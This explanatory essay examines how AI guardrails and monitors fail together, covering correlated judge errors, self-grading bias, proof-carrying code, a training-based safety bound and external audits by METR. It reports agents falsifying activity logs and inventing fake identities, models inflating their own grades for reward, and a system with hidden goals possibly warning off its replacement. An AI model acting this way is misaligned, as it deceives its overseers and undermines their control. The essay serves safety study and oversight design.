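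Judges can fail together even when different people build them, because some cases are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a model of this effect by Eckhardt and Lee to analyse AI systems that write and check software. Suppose 10% of harmful patches alter encryption code, and each judge misses 41% of those but only 1% of the rest. Each still misses 5% overall. Even if their misses are unrelated within each group, both miss

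0.10 × 0.41² + 0.90 × 0.01² ≈ 1.7%

That is almost seven times the 0.25% that the average miss rates suggest, and the judges share nothing except the difficulty of encryption.

Developers could train a second Scientist AI Predictor from a new random start, which would change its accidental errors. But two networks with the same data and prior have the same target, P_n, and more computing power is supposed to bring each of them closer to it. They would therefore become more alike as they improved. Both would still make the errors of P_n itself, such as missing an attack that left no trace in the data.

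The 2026 safety argument doesn't require an independent judge. It classes a Predictor as dangerous if the added risk of deploying it exceeds the limit under P_n, regardless of what its own guardrail estimates. The concern is that a network could underestimate harm on many guardrail queries and so approve its own answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce such a network, and the next section examines their bound. They leave open whether the guarantee holds when several Predictors interact.

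### Evidence that separate systems make the same mistakes

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs to the same specification for a missile-defence problem, and Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million test cases. On average, a program failed in only about 0.07% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many as independence would predict, and eight failed together in two cases. Ghanem's explanation is that people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult parts of a problem. Ghanem also reports substantial common failure in two 2026 preprints that repeated the experiment with coding agents.

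Language models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. For 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. For 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

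These percentages don't give the correlation that matters for a guardrail. A judge of patches can give only two verdicts, so two judges that are both wrong always agree, and what matters is how often that happens. A measure in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) comes closer. Among pairings where at least one of two models is wrong, it gives the share where both give the same wrong answer. The two judges in the table would score about 2.6% if independent, 36% with a correlation of 0.5, and 100% if identical.

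Forecasting is closer to a Predictor's work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. At an average correlation of 0.77, three equally good forecasters reduce error about as much as 1.2 independent ones would:

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

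Some of that correlation may be unavoidable. If two perfect forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, they have the same error, though neither made a mistake. This applies to people as well, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models vote on each question. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the majority often picked a shared wrong answer. Giving the weaker models equal votes presumably hurt too. A guardrail can do better than a majority vote by blocking an action when any judge flags it, but it then also blocks more harmless actions.

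Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more highly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies and have different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Two judges good enough to supervise a powerful system may therefore be among the least independent available.

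### Judges that favour their own answers

A model can overrate its own work because of the style. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) found that language models scored their own summaries above those by others, even when people considered them equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. Hiding the author's name won't fully remove this bias if the judge can recognise the writing.

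A model can also overrate an answer because it would have made the same mistake, even if it doesn't recognize the answer as its own. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company to mark other models' answers. The judges gave credit for errors they shared, so they overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. They also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves. A Scientist AI might not favor its own writing, but a second copy used as a judge would still approve errors it shared with the first.

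David Africa and Hans Ting found that self-grading can become much worse when a model's own grades set its reward. The two small language models they studied inflated their grades most in summarisation, where the right grade is a matter of judgement. The inflation shrank when the grades no longer affected the reward, but the models remained somewhat overconfident.

This matters for the 2026 design because the same weights produce both the answer and the estimate of harm. If developers rewarded the Predictor whenever its guardrail approved an answer, it could earn the reward by lowering its estimates of harm. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by banning training signals that depend on consequences, whether predicted or observed.

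### A test of predictive guardrails on AI agents

The closest experiment to the second-instance proposal so far uses ordinary language models. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired an AI agent with a predictor that forecasts whether the agent's next action will break a safety rule. By default, the same model played both roles. The agents worked without a predictor, with one they could consult, or with one that had to approve each eligible action before the agent could take it.

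The table compares four agent models, each run without a predictor and with compulsory approval. The first two columns are scores out of 100 on digital office tasks. The last is the percentage of simulated household tasks that the agent was confirmed to have completed safely.

| Agent | Safety score, office | Task completion, office | Safe success, household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
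| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

Compulsory approval made all four agents safer on office tasks, but only Gemini improved on household tasks. Compulsory approval also used about six times as much text processing per office task and three times as much per household task.

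Optional advice was less effective and sometimes harmful, lowering the office safety score by 3.4 points for Qwen and 1.9 for GLM. In one case, an agent received a forecast of zero risk for a publication and went ahead without checking further. A second copy's approval may therefore make the first copy less careful, and the calculation of joint misses doesn't include this effect.

A higher safety score also doesn't show that the judge was right. In one test with Qwen, Zhao and colleagues reversed the predictor's verdicts, so the guardrail allowed actions forecast as dangerous and blocked those forecast as safe. The safety score rose to 90.1, higher than with the real verdicts, but task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so a government comparing guardrails should check how much useful work each one lets through.

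Accuracy can mislead in a similar way. If 20 of 1,000 actions are risky, a judge that never objects is 98% accurate but misses all 20. Zhao and colleagues tested seven predictors on recorded runs and found that some were right about most actions but missed many of the risky ones. These predictors often missed more when forecasting several steps ahead.

They also gave the Qwen agent predictors from other companies. Compulsory approval raised its office safety score by 2.7 points with Gemini and 3.7 with DeepSeek, compared with 8.3 when Qwen judged itself. This is only weak evidence in favour of copies, because Qwen's score without a predictor varied by two points between these comparisons, and the reversed verdicts show that a judge can raise the score just by blocking more. The scores also don't measure whether Qwen and its copy overlooked the same dangers.

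### Choosing a less similar judge

Using a second judge from another developer is an obvious remedy, but a rough estimate from Kim and colleagues' analysis of the larger leaderboard suggests it only partly helps. When two otherwise average models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong option about 54% of the time if they have the same developer and base architecture, and about 40% of the time if they share neither. The rate expected by chance is about 13%, so changing both removes only about a third of the excess agreement.

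Ghanem notes that different companies usually train on overlapping public data, and that two separate organisations may license the same model. The organisations could therefore meet an engineering standard for independent verification, which covers technical, managerial and financial independence, while their models have the same blind spots. A model's label may not reveal such a connection. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

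Using different data addresses the problem more directly, because it changes P_n. A second developer with private records of outages might recognise an attack that never appeared in public data. But most of the useful data are public, and withholding them from one judge just to make the judges differ would make that judge worse. The gain is therefore largest when each developer has good evidence that the other lacks.

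Using judges with different priors helps when evidence is thin. Suppose the theory that a patch is malicious takes ten more bits to describe than the theory that it is harmless in one judge's language, but only three more in another's. The first judge starts with odds of malice of 1 to 1,024, and the second with odds of 1 to 8. If the evidence favours malice by 20 to 1, the first judge puts the chance of malice at about 2% and the second at about 71%. The second judge isn't necessarily right, but the engineer can see from the disagreement that the rating depends heavily on the prior. Two copies of the same judge could never reveal this, because they share a prior. If the evidence favoured malice by a million to one, both judges would put the chance above 99%.

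A weaker judge can be a better partner than a strong one if its errors are different. Suppose the second judge misses 20% of harmful patches, four times as many as the first, but the correlation between their misses is only 0.1. Both then miss

0.05 × 0.20 + 0.1 × √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.80) ≈ 1.9%

That is better than the 2.6% from a judge that is as good as the first but has a correlation of 0.5. The advantage disappears once the weaker judge's correlation exceeds about 0.19. A simple program that searches code for known faults is a good candidate for the weaker judge because it doesn't learn from the same text as the Predictor, but it finds only the faults its authors anticipated. A weak language model is a riskier choice because it may reject correct answers that are too difficult for it to evaluate.

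Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that deliberately different methods can do better than independent ones, because their failures can be negatively correlated. For example, when encryption faults and other faults are equally common, one judge might miss 10% of encryption faults and no others, while the second misses 10% of the other faults and no encryption faults. Each judge then misses 5% overall, but they never miss the same patch.

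Different judges also raise different false alarms. If each judge wrongly objects to 5% of harmless patches and one objection blocks a patch, two independent judges block 9.75% of harmless patches, while two identical ones block 5%. A firm may accept the extra false alarms when a harmful patch would do severe damage, or it may send disputed patches to a person.

Since brand, developer and architecture are all poor guides to independence, the firm has to measure it. Ghanem proposes comparing a checker's miss rate on faults made by the system it checks with its miss rate on faults planted independently of that system. The equivalent for two judges of patches is to count how many of the harmful patches missed by the first judge are also missed by the second. If the second judge misses 5% of all harmful patches but 52.5% of those the first missed, the ratio is 10.5, when independence would give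 1. The test needs a large sample, because 1,000 patches known to be harmful would supply only about 50 that the first judge missed. Someone other than the two judges also has to establish which patches are harmful.

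## Checks that do not depend on trusting the system

An untrusted source can still settle a question if it supplies evidence that other people can check. Suppose a system claims that 8,051 is not a prime number. The claim alone proves little, but if the system adds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, anyone can confirm it with one multiplication, even if the system is biased or malicious.

### A proof that a small program can check

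The computer scientist George Necula applied this idea to software in "Proof-Carrying Code" (1997). He wanted a computer to safely run programs from strangers without monitoring them as they ran.

1. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may write only to its own block of memory.
2. The stranger writes the program and attaches a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
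3. A small program on the owner's computer reads the code and works out a formula that guarantees, if true, that the code obeys the policy.
4. Another small program checks, step by step, that the attached proof establishes that formula.
5. If the proof passes, the computer runs the stranger's program without further checks.

Suppose the program writes to ten positions in memory, from a to a + 9, and its block runs from a to a + 15. The formula is then

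for every i from 0 to 9: a ≤ a + i ≤ a + 15

This one is easy to prove, but proofs for real programs can be long and hard to find. The stranger has to find them, and the owner can check them mechanically. The owner has to trust the two small programs and the policy, but not the stranger or the stranger's tools. If somebody alters the code on the way, either the proof fails or the altered code still obeys the policy.

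An AI agent that proposes a patch could attach a proof of this kind. The engineer would then not need a probability that the patch writes outside its own memory. Ghanem argues that formal checks can restore independence between an AI system that writes code and whatever verifies it, because a proof checker doesn't share a language model's blind spots. The argument applies only to the kinds of fault the checks cover. If the policy itself is mistaken, a patch with a valid proof could still send customers' data to a thief.

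The government can't get such a proof for the claim that deploying a monitor is safe. The checker needs the claim written as a formula, and nobody has a formula for "catastrophe". Bengio and colleagues let designers describe the harmful event H in ordinary language, but remark that a description able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend) by itself. The proof would also need premises about attackers, ministries and tired reviewers. The checker can't test these premises the way it can establish a program's behaviour from its code, and it would accept a valid proof even if they were false.

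Some claims about a Scientist AI are purely mathematical but still hard to certify. For example, the prior and the data determine whether P_n(serious damage | patch) is below 5%, but a proof would have to account for every candidate theory. The system could identify one theory it had neglected, and other people could recompute that theory's length and its fit to the data. No comparably short calculation shows that the system has neglected nothing, so it is harder to certify that an estimate is sound than to certify that it has a flaw.

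The Scientist AI can also return the intermediate statements behind an estimate, similar to the steps of a proof. Bengio and colleagues expect these to help auditors, because a misleading explanation should be inconsistent with the system's other probabilities. But Q supplies the probability of each step, so a reader who accepts the steps is still trusting Q. The steps become independent evidence only when someone checks them against other sources.

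### An argument from how the system was trained

People can also draw conclusions about a network from the process that produced it. The main theorem in the 2026 paper does this for the whole range of Predictors that a training process might yield:

P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than the limit A_safe, as judged by P_n. To define the two factors, R_shell and C_bad, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from P_n. Training starts from random weights, which determine what share of each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest such share. Training then lowers the loss, but it might also make dangerous Predictors more common among those with the same loss.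 C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply their share.

The proof is short. Suppose training has a 30% chance of ending in one band and a 70% chance of ending in another. In each band the dangerous share is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the overall chance is at most

0.3 × C_bad × R_shell + 0.7 × C_bad × R_shell = C_bad × R_shell

In a hypothetical case where R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C_bad is instead a billion, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is just algebra once they assume a limit on C_bad, so its usefulness depends on the reasons for thinking that R_shell and C_bad are both small.

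The argument that R_shell is small is geometric. Imagine a Predictor that answers a million queries, 10,000 of them safety-critical. Its training loss fixes the sum of its squared errors. If the errors point in a random direction, about 1% of that sum falls on the safety-critical queries. Suppose a dangerous Predictor needs at least 2% to fall there. By a formula in the paper's appendix, the share of Predictors that reach 2% is below 10^(−849).

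Errors in real networks are less evenly spread. One internal feature could lower thousands of harm estimates together, and if that hardly changed the training loss, dangerous Predictors might be common. Bengio and colleagues warn that their rarity argument can fail in this way. They reduce the risk by requiring training to include a minimum share of queries about harm, so that errors on those queries raise the loss. Starting with every estimate near 50% should also help, since a dangerous Predictor has to give very low estimates of harm.

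The argument for a small C_bad rests on consequence invariance. Dangerous Predictors are rare, and training that never rewards consequences gives no direct signal towards them. Training could still drift towards one by accident if something it responds to happens to correlate with danger. Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing Predictors with similar loss to test whether their gradients, or other quantities that guide training, predict a proxy for danger. If they do, C_bad may be large.

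The argument also assumes that nobody has engineered the prior or the data to steer deployment towards harm, and that a guardrail using P_n would keep the whole deployment within A_safe. If the last assumption failed, even a perfect copy of P_n would be dangerous. Readers who doubt the limit on C_bad can rely instead on a simpler result, that with enough computing power Q approaches P_n and inherits the safety of P_n's guardrail. But that result gives no guarantee for a network that is not yet close to P_n, as may be true of any real one.

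Nobody has measured either factor for a Scientist AI, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. R_shell is especially hard to compute because it includes the share of dangerous Predictors among random networks with low loss, and such networks are very rare. Bengio and colleagues suggest using methods from statistical physics that estimate how common rare states are.

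The bound is easier to refute than to confirm. If at most one training run in a million produced a dangerous Predictor, the chance of finding any in 1,000 independent runs would be at most 0.1%, so finding one would be strong evidence against the bound. That finding wouldn't show which factor was too large. If all 1,000 runs looked safe, the 3/n rule would support a bound of only 0.3%, and supporting a bound of one in a million would take about 3 million runs that all looked safe. Both calculations assume that the searchers can recognise a dangerous Predictor.

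Doubts about the assumptions matter far more than the size of the bound. Suppose officials are 90% confident that the assumptions hold, and would put the chance of a dangerous Predictor at 5% if they don't. Their overall estimate should be about

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.5%

A theorem that lowered the bound to one in a trillion would barely change this figure. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made the general point in "Probing the Improbable" (2010) that when an argument concludes that a risk is tiny, the chance that the argument is flawed may be much larger than the estimated risk.

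Even if every assumption holds, the theorem covers only some of what the government fears. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes it as a formal case about the Predictor developing hidden goals, not an absolute guarantee. The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor. It also excludes hazards that P_n fails to recognise, so a monitor that lets through a new kind of attack may still meet the definition of safe.

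The rarity argument is strongest for harms that need many coordinated errors, such as a gradual loss of human oversight. It is weaker in the engineer's case, because one malicious patch can cause serious damage after a single wrong rating.

### Tests with known answers

Testers can check for the engineer's kind of error by submitting patches whose effects somebody already knows. They often plant the faults themselves. Ghanem describes a large example, the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The competition's code contained 63 planted vulnerabilities, and the rules barred human help. The competing AI systems found 54 (86%) and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found.

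The same systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the code contained about

18 / 0.86 ≈ 21

real flaws, so around three remained. Without the planted faults, the organisers would have had no basis for guessing how many the systems had missed. The estimate is too low if real flaws are harder to find.

A known-answer test is reliable only if its answers are correct. Ghanem cites a model that scored 68% on a widely used vulnerability-detection test, using a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. When researchers removed duplicated and mislabelled examples, it scored about 3%. People who label patches for a test should also do so before they see the guardrail's rating. Otherwise they may repeat the guardrail's errors, which the test would then count as correct.

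Some tests need no answer key because they compare two answers that should match. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which. For example, renaming the variables in a program doesn't make it more or less secure, so a model's verdict on its security shouldn't change. In a study Ghanem cites, trivial renaming changed GPT-4's verdict in roughly one case in six, and adding irrelevant library functions changed it in about one in four.

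Testers also have to collect their own records when the system under test can act. *AI Safety* recounts that in the July 2026 attack on the software platform Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents developed ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another. About 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. In an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented online identities so that its malicious code would appear to have independent support. *AI Safety* recommends monitors that receive a one-way copy of an agent's actions and network traffic, never ask the agent questions, and report through a separate channel.

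Even careful tests may not carry over to real use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings tested.

### Outside evaluators in 2026

AI developers still produce much of the evidence about their own systems, sometimes with the systems' help. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. It noted that the figures came from ratings made by its own models. If Claude tends to overstate AI's contribution, the 26% is too high. A constant bias would be less able to explain the rise, but readers can't tell from the ratings alone whether the bias was constant.

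METR spent 11 weeks on a related question, how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, with access to the company's internal data and staff. It published its findings on 5 November. Benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for a company.

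Anthropic's formal estimate was much closer to METR's. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Outside access helped partly because it gave METR data that the public lacked.

But the public still can't see most of that data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster too. Unlike a proof, which anyone can check again, an audit like this requires readers to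 trust METR, though that is still better than having only Anthropic's word.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public, which makes its agreement more informative. In May, METR (2026) found that the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the dangers of automating AI research didn't adequately support its conclusion, and that the staff survey in that section provided little evidence about the overall risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

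In September, developers promised more access of this kind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place outside evaluators inside the company and let them publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar commitment within days. On 29 September, leaders of six companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator.

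Two people familiar with the negotiations that followed said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun to receive employee-level access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. It also reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which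 METR may question publicly. Evaluators at the lowest of three levels of access still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

These terms might not be enough to evaluate a Scientist AI, because an evaluator without access to the training code would have to take the developer's word for consequence invariance.

Money is another threat to independence. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consultancy that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic and that Anthropic will pay directly for the evaluation (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research on financial auditing, where such incentives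 bias findings in management's favour. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers have given it free access and computing credits, according to its *Featured Research* page.

American developers make most of these arrangements voluntarily, except where state laws such as Illinois's audit law, SB 315, apply. A government that plans to buy a monitor has more leverage than the public because it can refuse to buy unless the developer gives access to an evaluator the government chooses.

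### What the system's own answer is still good for

An evaluator with limited time has to decide where to look, and the system's self-assessment can help with that. Suppose testers have 300 harmful patches spread evenly over 30 kinds, so that ten involve encryption. If the guardrail misses 20% of harmful encryption patches, it still has about an 11% chance of catching all ten:

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

If the guardrail reports that its encryption ratings are unreliable, the testers can write 100 harmful encryption patches to check. If the report is right, the chance that the guardrail catches every one is about 2 in 10 billion. The testers don't have to believe the report, because their own results will confirm or refute it. A mistaken report wastes some effort, and a deceptive one might draw them away from the real weakness, so they should choose part of the test at random.

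A self-assessment can also be a reason to stop. In the earlier example, 1% of safe systems and 5% of unsafe ones assess themselves as dangerous. Suppose there are 900 safe and 100 unsafe systems. If officials deployed every system that assessed itself as safe, they would deploy 95 of the unsafe ones. If they instead required strong outside evidence for every system and also paused any that assessed itself as dangerous, they would pause 14 systems because of their self-assessments, five of them unsafe. Delaying the nine safe systems is reasonable if a pause does little harm and deploying an unsafe system could be catastrophic.

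The government's rule could be as simple as this:

| Outside evidence | System reports danger | System reports safety |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Pause and investigate | Proceed |
| Weak | Don't deploy; investigate | Don't deploy |

When the system reports safety, the decision is exactly what it would have been if nobody had asked.

The engineer can still use the guardrail every day. *AI Safety* describes a deployment layer that uses the Predictor's estimates to allow an agent's action, require more checks or human approval, or block it. Once outside tests have established how often the guardrail misses harmful patches, the engineer can reasonably let a low estimate of harm count in favour of a routine patch. But those tests don't measure how reliable the guardrail is when asked about its own deployment.

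Shutting down the monitor also needs care. An attacker who learned to trigger admissions of danger could shut down a sound monitor, and a system with hidden goals might warn against an update that would replace it. People should therefore investigate any report of danger, with a tested fallback ready, and the report should never give the system more control. The government also needs a plan for pausing the agents, since switching off only the monitor could leave thousands of them running unsupervised.
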